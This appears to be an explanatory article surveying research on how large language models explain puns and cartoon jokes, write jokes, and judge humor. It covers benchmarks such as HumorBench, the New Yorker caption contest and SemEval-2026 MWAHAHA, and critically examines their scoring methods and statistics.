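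ChatGPT also explained jokes that didn't exist. In one of the rarer jokes it generated, a cookie goes to the gym to get "a-cookie-dized". Jentzsch and Kersting could find no joke in this, but when asked why it was funny, ChatGPT replied that the word is a pun on "categorized" and that the cookie is trying to fit into a certain mold. The reply is structured like a good explanation of a pun, with two words and a link between them, but the words barely sound alike. Jentzsch and Kersting gave examples of these invented explanations but did not measure how often they occurred.

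The question had encouraged ChatGPT to invent an explanation by calling the text a funny joke. ChatGPT was harder to fool when the researchers asked what kind of sentence a text was, without mentioning jokes. They removed the wordplay and either the question-and-answer form or the silly subject from each of the 25 jokes, and ChatGPT called none of the 50 resulting texts a joke. When they removed only the wordplay, it still called a little under half of the texts jokes. It also failed to identify about half of the real jokes when the researchers rewrote them as single sentences with the pun intact. That result is ambiguous, since someone who saw the pun could still reasonably call the text a statement.

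### The New Yorker caption contest

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in suggestions, and the editors pick three finalists. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), Hessel, Marasović and colleagues built three tests from 14 years of this contest. They added results for GPT-4 in 2023.

In the matching test, a model has to pick a cartoon's caption from five options, four of which were finalists for other cartoons. One cartoon shows people with enormous mugs, and its caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A reader has to work out that a mug that size needs a lot of milk. The best model working from the images, a fine-tuned version of the image-and-text model CLIP, chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people and 20% for guessing. Much of this gap came from poor vision, since GPT-4 scored 84.5% when it read people's descriptions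 of the cartoons instead. The human score comes from only three people, two of them among the researchers. Matching also doesn't always require getting the joke, because a model can sometimes pick the right caption by noticing that it mentions something in the picture.

The second test was to rank a finalist caption above one that had not reached the final. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd's preferences 73% of the time, compared with 84% for people, though Zhou, Chen and colleagues later revisited that comparison in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*.

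For the explanation test, one of the researchers wrote 651 explanations of cartoons, as if to a friend who didn't get the joke, and skipped any cartoon the researcher didn't understand. Crowd workers then compared 130 of these explanations with ones by GPT-4, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human one in 68% of pairs. In an earlier round against a fine-tuned GPT-3, the figure was 88%.

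Three workers voted on each pair of explanations. All three preferred the human explanation in 39 cases and GPT-4's in 8, and they split on the other 83. In the 39 unanimous losses, GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and in the caption one of them dislikes modern architecture. GPT-4 identified the hole as the modern architecture. In 5 of its 8 unanimous wins, however, both explanations had the same idea and differed only in style. A preference vote therefore can't show whether an explanation is correct or just well written.

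### HumorBench

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist instead of preferences. Its benchmark, HumorBench, has about 300 captioned cartoons from the *New Yorker* contest and the cartoon archive Cartoonstock. A model reads the caption and a neutral description of the cartoon, then explains the joke in under 200 words. For each cartoon, the researchers wrote one to three elements, each a single fact that any correct explanation has to include. GPT-4o checks the explanation for each element separately, and the score is the share of elements it finds.

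One cartoon shows a man in a suit with an American-flag pin speaking at a podium in a forest clearing. Aides stand behind him, and a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds look on. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." Its rubric has two elements: that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and that "weasel" here means both the animal and the insult. Consider three possible explanations:

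- *It's absurd for a politician to campaign among animals.* This covers neither element, and would fit any caption under the same drawing.
- *He says he is a weasel so that the animals will see him as one of them.* This also covers neither, since it treats the weasel only as an animal.
- *Voters call slippery politicians weasels, and this one offers the word as a credential to voters who are animals.* This covers both.

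The second explanation deserves more credit than it gets. Candidates like to present themselves as one of the people they are addressing, and the caption parodies this. The rubric doesn't mention the parody, so an explanation can earn full marks without it. The rubric's two elements also overlap, because a model that gives both meanings of "weasel" has nearly stated the insult and so gets two points for one insight.

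Narad and colleagues started with 655 elements. They had GPT-4o grade sample explanations ten times each, and rewrote or dropped the elements on which its verdicts kept changing, which left 499. This made the grading more consistent, but it may have removed some of the benchmark's subtler elements, since a model is more likely to grade those inconsistently. A former chief cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* checked 30 of the remaining elements and found them all fair.

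They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with 300 by human experts, and the two agreed 92% of the time. When an explanation lacked an element, GPT-4o passed it anyway 14.8% of the time. When an explanation did contain the element, GPT-4o failed it 6.5% of the time. Narad and colleagues concluded that the grader is lenient and that the scores are upper bounds. The grader is lenient in the sense that it forgives a missing element more often than it overlooks a present one. But a good explainer omits few elements, which leaves the grader little to forgive. If a model really covers a share *t* of the elements, its expected score is

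score = *t* × (1 − 0.065) + (1 − *t*) × 0.148

The two kinds of error cancel out at a score of about 69%. The grader's scores are too high below that point and too low above it. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 87.5%, which by this formula means it covered about 92% of the elements. The correction assumes that GPT-4o makes errors at the same rate on o3's explanations as on those of the three models the experts checked.

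Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 80% on Narad and colleagues' *HumorBench*. The benchmark's leaderboard is dated July 2025, so these scores are not direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

Narad and colleagues also scored the models on the 100 elements that models missed most often. The best score was again o3's, at 59.85%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54%, while GPT-4o scored 43%. Low scores were guaranteed, because the researchers picked elements that these same models had often missed. The subset is more useful for showing what kinds of things the models missed.

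In one hard cartoon, two sharks face each other, one with a person standing on its back, and the caption is a request for help carrying the groceries. Only 40% of models explained that the person is the groceries. In another, one of Santa's elves reads a message from him that goes "way, way beyond jolly", and no model explained that Santa is a boss making advances to an employee. Toxic or shocking jokes were hardly more common in the hard subset (26.6%) than in the whole benchmark (25.7%), so there is little sign that models avoid such subjects because developers train them to be inoffensive. Wordplay was somewhat less common in the hard subset (19.0% against 24.4%), which suggests that puns were among the easier jokes.

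Other hard elements may be ones that people would also leave out. In one cartoon, a man sits contentedly on a giant egg, and one of two women watching says that she doesn't know how to tell him it's not his. Only 27% of models included the required element, that humans don't lay eggs, but a person explaining the cartoon might think it too obvious to mention. Narad and colleagues say that several of the hard examples are easy for humans, but they report no human score on the benchmark.

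### Does scientific reasoning help with jokes?

Models that did well on HumorBench also tended to do well on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and ARC-AGI, which has abstract puzzles. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, was .74 for GPQA. For ARC-AGI it was .65, or .94 after Narad and colleagues excluded OpenAI's o-series, whose ARC-AGI scores came from versions tuned for that test. Judging by the reported significance levels, the .74 was based on only nine models and the .94 on six. With six models, a correlation of .94 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. Larger and newer models are better at most things, so some correlation would be expected even if jokes and science draw on different skills.

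Comparisons between models built on the same base are more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code. It beat V3 on HumorBench, scoring 51% on the hard subset to V3's 40%. It also did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, whose training included other material such as reading comprehension. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, a smaller model whose reasoning training covered only mathematics and code, also beat its base version. Understanding a cartoon often requires searching through possible connections, with false starts, so practice at searching for proofs could plausibly help.

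But part of the gain could come from length. Both of these models include their working in their answers. Narad and colleagues kept the last 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of every answer, several times the 200 words they had asked for, and told the grader not to penalize extra details. A model that considers four interpretations and settles on the wrong one could still pass. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence because it keeps its working separate from its answer. It scored 80% on the full benchmark, compared with 72% for V3. More reasoning did not always help, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 80% to 84% with a small reasoning budget and then got worse as the budget grew.

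### Puns with the pun removed

All of the captions in HumorBench are real jokes. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested how models handle texts that only look like jokes. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to identify the puns in a standard collection of puns and non-puns derived from the 2017 competition. GPT-4o scored 93 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 91 on F1, which combines recall (the share of the puns that a model finds) with precision (the share of its "pun" verdicts that are right).

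Detecting puns in the standard collection is easier than it sounds because many follow stock patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." In the test portion, 173 texts contained one of six such patterns, and 171 of those were puns. A program that labeled every text with one of these patterns a pun would be right about 99% of the time on them. Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore assembled 1,200 texts with the same patterns, half of them puns and half not. One pair begins "I used to be a comedian, but my life became" and ends with either "a joke" or "chaotic". DeepSeek-R1 still found 98% of the puns, but its precision fell to 70%, compared with the 50% it would get by labeling every text a pun.

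For their hardest test, they took 200 puns and replaced the punning word in four ways. Their example is a pun about long fairy tales, in which "dragon" sounds like "drag on".

| What replaces "dragon" | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| A word close in meaning to the punning word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern. |
| A word close in meaning to the hidden phrase | Long fairy tales have a tendency to prolong. |
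| A nonsense phrase that sounds similar | Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone. |
| A random word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick. |

None of the altered sentences is a pun, so the correct answer is always no. GPT-4o did best overall, but it answered correctly for only 33% of the sentences with similar-sounding nonsense and 59% of those like "prolong". The models were right more than 80% of the time on random sentences that had never been puns, so they mostly mislabeled sentences that resembled puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models restore the original word as they process the sentence.

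A person might do the same with "brag gone". Someone who hears "drag on" in it could call it a bad pun rather than no pun, and the researchers concede that some of their texts may contain accidental puns. The sentence with "prolong" is much harder to defend as a pun, because the word simply gives the intended meaning and only the fairy tales suggest a dragon. Yet GPT-4o called 41% of such sentences puns.

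The models also had to justify their verdicts by giving the punning word, the word it evokes and the meaning of each. Five native English speakers analyzed 80 wrong answers from each of the three best models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the sentence didn't support one of the meanings the model claimed. In 50, the model had paired words that don't sound or look enough alike to make a pun. These are the same kind of invention as the cookie at the gym, but this time the researchers hadn't told the model that the text was a joke, so a leading question can't be the only cause. Still, requiring a justification raised the models' precision by 9.8% on the texts with stock patterns.

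### Which jokes are hardest to explain?

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, split explanations of puns into parts, much as Narad and colleagues later did with cartoons. For 100 puns of each kind, three annotators checked whether the explanation gave the two words and their two meanings. The models had difficulty almost only with heterographic puns, where the second word doesn't appear in the text. The table shows how often explanations of these puns included each part.

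| Part of the explanation | Llama2-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word on the page | 69% | 91% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Its meaning | 47% | 82% | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| The word it evokes | 11% | 55% | 84% | 90% | 97% |
| The meaning of that word | 13% | 57% | 78% | 85% | 93% |

Models learn from written text, which represents sound only indirectly, so "peace" and "piece" are less obviously alike to a model than to someone who can say them aloud. By 2024, this difference had nearly disappeared for the best models. GPT-4 also compared whole explanations in pairs, and often rated those by GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as equal to or better than people's. It agreed with the annotators on 88% of a sample, but may have somewhat favored GPT-4-Turbo's explanations because the two models are closely related.

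The same models were worse at writing puns. Given two words and their meanings, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a successful pun 60% of the time when the words were spelled alike and 51% when they were not, while annotators accepted 86% and 84% of the human puns. A common failure, which Xu and colleagues call lazy pun generation, was to put both meanings into the sentence separately. One human pun reads, "When longshoremen show up late for work they get docked." A model wrote that a sailor's pay "was docked after he struggled to dock on time", which uses the word once for each sense, so neither use has a double meaning.

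GPT-4-Turbo compared less well with people at writing puns than at explaining them, the opposite of what the Generative AI Paradox might lead one to expect. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because nobody measured how well people explain puns when their own are no better than GPT-4-Turbo's.

Most jokes aren't puns, though. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, collected 600 jokes, 150 each of four types:

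- homographic puns
- heterographic puns
- popular jokes from the forum Reddit that need only common knowledge, such as one that defines a church as a book club stuck on one book for years
- popular Reddit jokes about people and events in the news, such as advice to mourners at the funeral of Stan Lee, of Marvel Comics, to stay after the ceremony, because Marvel's films have extra scenes after the credits

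Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 each wrote an explanation of every joke. One of the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy (whether it was correct) and completeness (whether it left anything out), and counted it as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two outside raters scored a sample of 320 explanations and agreed with the researcher 80.5% of the time on whether an explanation was good.

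Homographic puns were the easiest for nearly every model, followed by heterographic puns, general Reddit jokes and topical ones. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each factor multiplies the odds of a good explanation. The coefficients, apparently measured against heterographic puns, were 0.583 for homographic puns, −0.511 for general Reddit jokes and −0.574 for topical jokes. Raising *e* to these powers gives multipliers of about 1.8, 0.60 and 0.56. Using the larger model of a pair multiplied the odds by 5.5, a far larger effect than any difference between types of joke. The estimated odds fell much more from puns to general Reddit jokes than from general to topical jokes.

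GPT-4o did best on every type of joke, but no model was reliable on all four. The models' explanations were more often incomplete than wrong. One topical joke attributes a detergent brand's expensive Super Bowl advertisement to sales in the new teenage snack market. It refers to the Tide Pod Challenge of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all recognized the reference. The smaller versions didn't, and GPT-4o Mini's explanation was that teenagers are messy eaters and so need more detergent. Like the account of the cookie at the gym, this is a plausible story made up to fill a gap, though in this case there was a real joke to explain.

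DeepSeek's reasoning models did worse here than on HumorBench. The 70-billion-parameter version didn't beat the best ordinary models, and the 8-billion-parameter version came last. Both were Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, whereas Narad and colleagues tested R1 itself. The scoring also differed. Loakman and colleagues took marks off for false statements, while HumorBench ignored anything beyond the required elements, so a model that reasons its way to several interpretations would lose points only on Loakman and colleagues' test.

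### What does a correct explanation prove?

When a model explains a joke, it may be repeating something it has read. Loakman and colleagues think it likely that their models had seen most of the 600 jokes during training, since all the Reddit ones date from 2008 to 2019. They looked for published explanations of a sample and rarely found any, which makes sense, because people seldom ask for an explanation of a joke that everybody gets. The models therefore probably didn't recite most of their explanations word for word. But a familiar joke is easier to explain even without an explanation to copy. A model that has seen many versions of the "two-tired" joke, for example, doesn't have to work out where the pun is.

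Memory can also hurt performance. In the test with altered puns, a model that knows the original about the dragon may be more likely to read it into "brag gone". A high score on famous puns and a low one on altered puns could both come from the same tendency to complete familiar text. New jokes would help, but they are scarce. Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 128 puns from websites and memory, including some they invented. GPT-4o's best F1 score on these puns and their rewritten versions was 87, against 93 on the standard collection. However, some of the puns were already online, and the non-puns also differed from those in the standard collection, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to memory.

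A more serious problem is that most of these experiments reveal in the question that there is a joke. Jentzsch and Kersting asked why "this joke is funny", Loakman and colleagues asked for an explanation of "the following joke", and Narad and colleagues told the model it was a humor expert looking at a caption contest. Xu and colleagues measured how much such hints matter by asking about the same texts with one prompt that leaned toward "pun" and another that leaned toward "non-pun". GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly rejected only 22% of the non-puns in the homographic set with the first prompt, but 73% with the second. GPT-4-Turbo's rate rose only from 63% to 68%.

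These rates show that a "pun" verdict can be weak evidence that a text is a pun. Under the prompt leaning toward "pun", GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled 99% of puns and 78% of non-puns as puns. If half the texts are puns, its verdict raises the probability that a text is a pun from 50% to 99/(99 + 78), or 56%. For GPT-4-Turbo, with a definition and six examples added to the prompt, the rates were 99% and 24%, which raises the probability to 80%. The non-puns were mostly proverbs and other kinds of jokes, so they were harder to reject than ordinary sentences. Similarly, if a model would explain a text just as fluently whether or not it contained a joke, the fluency is not evidence of comprehension.

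Some explanations are true of almost any joke. The smaller Gemini and Llama models said that the detergent joke was funny because it was absurd, which is equally true of the weasel, shark and cookie jokes. HumorBench catches such answers by requiring specific elements, but it doesn't penalize false additions. *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. An explanation must rely only on the text and stated common-sense assumptions, identify the true mechanism, account for why the humor works or fails, and add no unsupported facts. Including failure is important because it requires a model to be able to say that a joke doesn't work. So far, the standard has mostly been used in manual reviews of a few examples.

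The joke about bakers who knead the dough can serve as a test of this kind. A model that explains it correctly may already know the joke, or may only know that riddles about bakers involve puns on bread. Its explanation is much better evidence of understanding if the model, shown the "pastry" version without being told whether it is a joke, also says that the pun on money is gone. Neither HumorBench nor the study of 600 jokes included this test. The study of altered puns included a simpler form of it, and as of early 2025 even the best of the seven models often found a pun that was no longer there.

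## Can models write funny jokes and pick out the funnier ones?

Sakabe and colleagues tested both abilities in the same three models, using the Japanese comedy game oogiri. Spring 2025 versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote answers to prompts, then rated answers written by people and by models. The models' answers were funnier than weak human answers and slightly less funny than average ones. The models' ratings had little relation to how funny people found the answers.

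The researchers chose 200 prompts from two oogiri websites, half of them texts and half pictures. A typical text prompt is "a taxi driver who has awakened", and in one answer the driver offers to make the traffic jam disappear. For each prompt they collected eight answers:

- the human answers with the most votes, an average number of votes and the fewest votes
- one humorous answer from each of the three models
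- a deliberately serious answer from GPT-4.1
- the top-voted answer to a different prompt

Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness, novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence and empathy (how relatable the answer is). No rater saw two answers to the same prompt. The models rated the same answers on the same scales. The table shows the average funniness scores.

| Answer | Rated by people | By GPT-4.1 | By Gemini 2.5 Pro | By Claude Sonnet 4 |
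|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4.1, serious on purpose | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Winner from a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

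The best human answers were well ahead of the models', but they had also been selected much more strictly. The researchers used only prompts with at least 10 answers on one website and at least 100 on the other, and then chose the prompts whose winning answers were most popular. Each model wrote a single answer, so it is fairer to compare it with the average human answer, which Gemini nearly matched.

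The models' ratings hardly distinguished good answers from bad ones. People scored the most popular human answers 1.33 points higher than the least popular, compared with a difference of 0.25 for Claude, 0.18 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for Gemini. Across all the answers, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's funniness scores was .27 for Claude, .22 for GPT-4.1 and .17 for Gemini, where 0 means no relation.

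The models put the three human answers in the right order 51 to 54% of the time, which Sakabe and colleagues interpret as some ability to rank. If Sakabe and colleagues counted pairs of answers, as the closeness of the models' averages suggests, guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the human ratings are roughly normally distributed, their averages and spreads imply that four raters together would do much better, matching the order of the website's votes for about 80% of pairs.

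The models did agree with people that the serious answers weren't funny, and they ranked the three models in the same order as people did, with Gemini first and Claude last. Comparing two writers over 200 prompts is much easier than comparing two jokes, because many of the errors cancel out. Errors that favor one kind of writer don't cancel out, and all three judges showed one such error, self-preference, by scoring the models' answers about level with the best human ones or higher.

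Gemini was the best writer of the three models but the worst judge by correlation, while Claude was the worst writer and the best judge. Three models are too few to establish a trade-off between writing and judging, but the result is a reason not to use one ability to predict the other.

### Novelty and empathy

Funniness was most closely associated with empathy in people's ratings and with novelty in all three models' ratings. One prompt asked for a line to say while tearing up a coupon. The top human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!", and people gave it 3.00 for empathy and 2.00 for funniness. GPT-4.1's answer, which asked whether the coupon now had zero calories, scored 1.25 and 0.75.

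Sakabe and colleagues conclude that lack of empathy is the models' main weakness as writers. Of the five qualities other than funniness, each model trails the best human answers most on empathy. But so do average human answers, which scored 2.10 on empathy compared with 2.62 for the best. Gemini scored 2.05, about the same as the average human answer, and scored higher than it on clarity and relevance. GPT-4.1 (1.86) and Claude (1.83) were further behind on empathy, so the conclusion fits them better.

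The association doesn't show that empathy causes funniness, either. The same person gave all six scores, and laughing at an answer may have led them to rate it as more relatable. GPT-4.1's serious answers also scored higher for empathy (2.02) than its jokes did, though they weren't funny.

### Writing many jokes and choosing one

Other comparisons with human jokes have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which stand-up comedians often found models' material generic or bland. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite 2024 blind tests in which models' jokes were as good as human ones once the prompts broke the work into steps, such as brainstorming associations. They also point out that comedians or online voters have usually already selected the human jokes in such comparisons, while the models' jokes are unfiltered.

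A model could write fifty jokes and submit the best one, if it can tell which is best. Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that choosing the best joke is now the main obstacle, because models can easily produce plausible candidates. They built a system on this principle for MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate), a competition for joke-writing programs at SemEval-2026, part of a series of shared tests for language technology.

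*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) asked for short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, and for funny captions for GIFs. Each text joke had to meet a condition, such as including two rarely paired words or relating to a recent headline, so that memorized jokes would be useless. People then chose the funnier of two entries without a scoring scale. According to the MWAHAHA results page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organizers also paid raters.

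For each prompt, Tikhonov and Ivanov generated 50 candidate jokes with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They chose among the jokes with a preference model, a small statistical model that predicts which of two jokes people will prefer. An LLM compares the jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor, and the preference model weights these comparisons to match past human votes. The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

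The organizers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, also tied for first place in every part of the competition. Most of the elaborate systems beat it only by amounts within the margin of error, which was wide. Tikhonov and Ivanov's English system had a rating of 1041 with a 95% interval from 1009 to 1064, on a scale where a lead of 55 points means winning about 58% of comparisons. The competition therefore could not rule out a modest benefit from choosing among many drafts, but 37 teams failed to demonstrate a large one. Tikhonov and Ivanov also could not train on votes from the competition's own voters, so they used 2,543 comparisons from their joke-rating website instead.

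The placings don't always measure what models can do alone. Utsav Arora's BAHAHA system (2026), which came second in Chinese, chose its jokes by combining automatic ranking with human judgment.

### Tournaments with LLM judges

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used LLM judges instead of human voters to run tournaments between nine models on 700 prompts, 300 of them from MWAHAHA. The judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, each compared 25,200 pairs of jokes, picking a winner and noting the comic mechanisms and the loser's faults. GPT-5 came first, winning 84% of its comparisons. The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (Kendall's τ = .889), disagreeing on 2 of the 36 pairs of models.

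Agreement between two judges doesn't show that people would agree with either. To check, three people voted on 90 of the pairs, chosen so that both jokes were funny. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate expected if verdicts were unrelated to the pairs. Alpha ranged from .33 to .45 between two people and from .43 to .46 between the Llama judge and one person. It was .51 between the two LLM judges. The Llama judge appears to agree with a person about as well as another person does.

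However, raters flipping coins might score about as well. Ajayi and Mitra recorded each verdict as the name of the winning model. If nine models win about equally often, two verdicts picked at random name different models 8/9 of the time, so the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ, is about .89. Two raters who flip a coin for each pair disagree half the time, which gives an alpha of 1 − .5/.89 = .44. If the verdicts had been recorded as "first joke" or "second joke", alpha would be 0. Assuming Ajayi and Mitra used the standard calculation, their figures are compatible with almost no agreement beyond chance on these pairs, even between people.

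The percentages in Ajayi and Mitra's *HumorGen* (2026) support this less flattering reading. Three people judged 60 pairs and all agreed on 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected from three coin flips. The LLM judge matched the people's consensus on 58.3% of pairs and their individual votes 52.4% of the time. A coin would match the consensus on at least that many pairs (35 of 60) about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra call the 58.3% well above chance. (If ties were a common verdict, chance would be lower.) Like the oogiri ratings, the tournaments may still put writers in roughly the right order when the judge is poor at individual jokes, particularly where the gap is as wide as GPT-5's lead over the weakest models.

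*HumorGen* also used the same judge in training and testing. Ajayi and Mitra had two larger models write 24 jokes per prompt in the style of six personas, including an absurdist and a cynic. The Llama judge ranked the jokes, and a model with 7 billion parameters learned from the top ten for each prompt. It then came third out of 15 models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a tournament judged by Llama. The small model may have become funnier, or it may have learned to write the kind of jokes Llama ranks highly. The Qwen judge, which did not help choose the training jokes, produced a similar ranking, so the result is not peculiar to Llama. But a smaller model from the same Qwen 2.5 series as this judge helped write the training jokes, and the two judges seem to favor similar jokes anyway.

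Further training on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian lowered the small model's rating from 1084 to 653. Ajayi and Mitra reasonably explain the drop by saying that stand-up depends on live delivery, but an LLM judge whose ratings didn't match a comedy audience's taste would have produced the same drop.

Training the model on the writers' planning notes as well as the finished jokes usually lowered its place in the rankings, apparently because it began to include explanations in its jokes.

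### Ranking cartoon captions

The largest source of human judgments is the *New Yorker* caption contest, which also supplied the cartoons for Hessel and colleagues' tests and much of HumorBench. The magazine receives more than 6,000 captions a week, and voters on its website rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. According to *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026), *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) assembled 250 million of these ratings and found systematic differences between how models and people ranked the captions.

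Zhou and colleagues used this collection to study why models rank captions badly. In their easier test, one caption comes from the voters' top ten and the other from around 1,000th place. In the harder one, the captions come from around 30th and 300th place. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

They first made sure that the models had accurate descriptions of the drawings. GPT-4o had described 379 cartoons, and 89 of the descriptions contained errors. For example, it described a turtle facing a snake when the cartoon showed two snakes, one with the tail of a half-eaten animal hanging from its mouth. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%.

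The next possible cause was that the model didn't get the joke. A humor expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, captured what was funny. With these explanations in its prompt, GPT-4o improved only from 73% to 76%. The wording of the request for explanations may partly explain the small gain. It presented the caption as the winner and asked why it was funny, which encourages the model to make a strong case even for a caption in 1,000th place, and two strong cases don't show which caption is funnier.

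They then asked the models to judge as one of nine personas would, including a lawyer who had grown up in New York reading the magazine, a literature student and the contest's founder, Bob Mankoff. The best result was 76.5% for GPT-4o as a female lawyer, three points above the score with no persona. That gain could be luck, because the standard error on the 200 pairs in this test is about three points and the best of nine attempts will usually look good by chance. In the larger final test, GPT-4o scored only 67.3% with its best persona, worked examples and o1-preview's explanations.

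Training on the voters' choices made far more difference. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, 20 for each of 279 cartoons, to pick the caption that voters preferred. They tested it on 100 other cartoons and recruited five experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, for comparison.

| Who ranked the captions | Top ten against about 1,000th | About 30th against about 300th |
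|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1, prompted | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The fine-tuned model did better than the average expert but worse than the majority vote or the best expert, Mankoff. These comparisons are rough because the experts and the models ranked different pairs. The experts saw 50 pairs of each kind, with captions placed exactly 1st and 1,000th or 30th and 300th, while the models ranked many more pairs, with captions drawn from ranges such as 1st to 10th. A first-placed caption should be slightly easier to recognize than a tenth-placed one. The experts also saw the drawings, while the models read descriptions. The standard error on the majority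 vote is 5.2 points, so its 1.6-point lead over the model could easily be due to chance.

Another difference is that the experts had to choose the caption they found funniest, while the fine-tuned model had learned to predict the voters' choices. An expert who dislikes a popular caption loses a point, even if they know it's popular.

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models to find what is odd in a drawing and work out how each caption makes sense of it before choosing one. In one worked example, a giant amoeba sits in an airplane seat and its neighbor complains that, single-celled or not, it should have bought two seats. Their largest model, which has 72 billion parameters and works directly from the drawings, picked the voters' favorite 76.1% of the time, more often than any other model they tested and more often than non-expert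 people. Part of the training reward is for picking the caption that voters liked, so the method teaches comprehension and preferences together, and the score alone doesn't show which of the two improved.

### Models that agree with each other

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence on a black card with a phrase from a white card, often with crude results. Fettach and colleagues obtained records of an online version in which one player sees a black card and picks the funniest of ten white cards. Between January and March 2026, they gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different order each time.

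The models picked the same card as the human player in 13 to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random picks. Claude did best, and DeepSeek and GPT did worst. A rule that ignores the black card and always picks the white card with the best record in other games would match 19% of the time, more than any of the models. Pairs of models agreed with each other more often, in 21 to 45% of rounds. When the order of the cards changed, each model repeated its choice 50 to 63% of the time.

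Part of this inconsistency comes from position bias, a tendency to pick a card because of its place in the list. DeepSeek favored the third card, Grok the last one and Claude the early ones. The bias was strongest in DeepSeek, although, judging from the published statistics, it chose the third card at most about 23% of the time, compared with the 10% expected without bias.

The models' choices also differed from people's by subject. Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok chose bodily humor for 31 to 40% of their cards, compared with 21% for people. These four also picked more sexual cards than people did, while GPT picked fewer sexual cards and more about miscellaneous objects. All five models chose cards about politics and society less often than people did (6 to 8%, against 14%), and the same was true of identity (3 to 5%, against 10%), perhaps because developers train models to avoid giving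 offense.

To see how much these habits explain, the researchers predicted each model's choices from the positions and subjects of the white cards, ignoring the black card. The predictions were right for 36% of Grok's choices, 35% of DeepSeek's and 34% of Gemini's, but only 24% of Claude's and 17% of GPT's. For Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, that is more than half the rate at which the model repeats its own choice. Much of what looks like a sense of humor in these models is therefore a preference for certain cards, regardless of the black card.

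Fettach and colleagues suggest that position and subject together explain much of the agreement between models. Shared subjects can explain it, but position bias can't, because the researchers compared one model's choices in the first run with another's in the second, after reshuffling the cards. A shared habit of picking the third card would lead the models to different cards and make them agree less.

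The test required the models to reply with only the number and text of a card, which gave them little chance to think before choosing. They might choose differently if they could work through the ten possible jokes first.

### Is it taste or comprehension?

A reader may have understood both the joke about birds flying south and the one about bakers and dough, and simply prefer the first. Another reader, who finds the "pastry" version of the baker joke just as good as the original, has probably missed the second meaning of "dough". Both will disagree with a majority that votes for "dough", and a ranking score counts the two disagreements in the same way, so we need other evidence to tell which kind of error a model makes.

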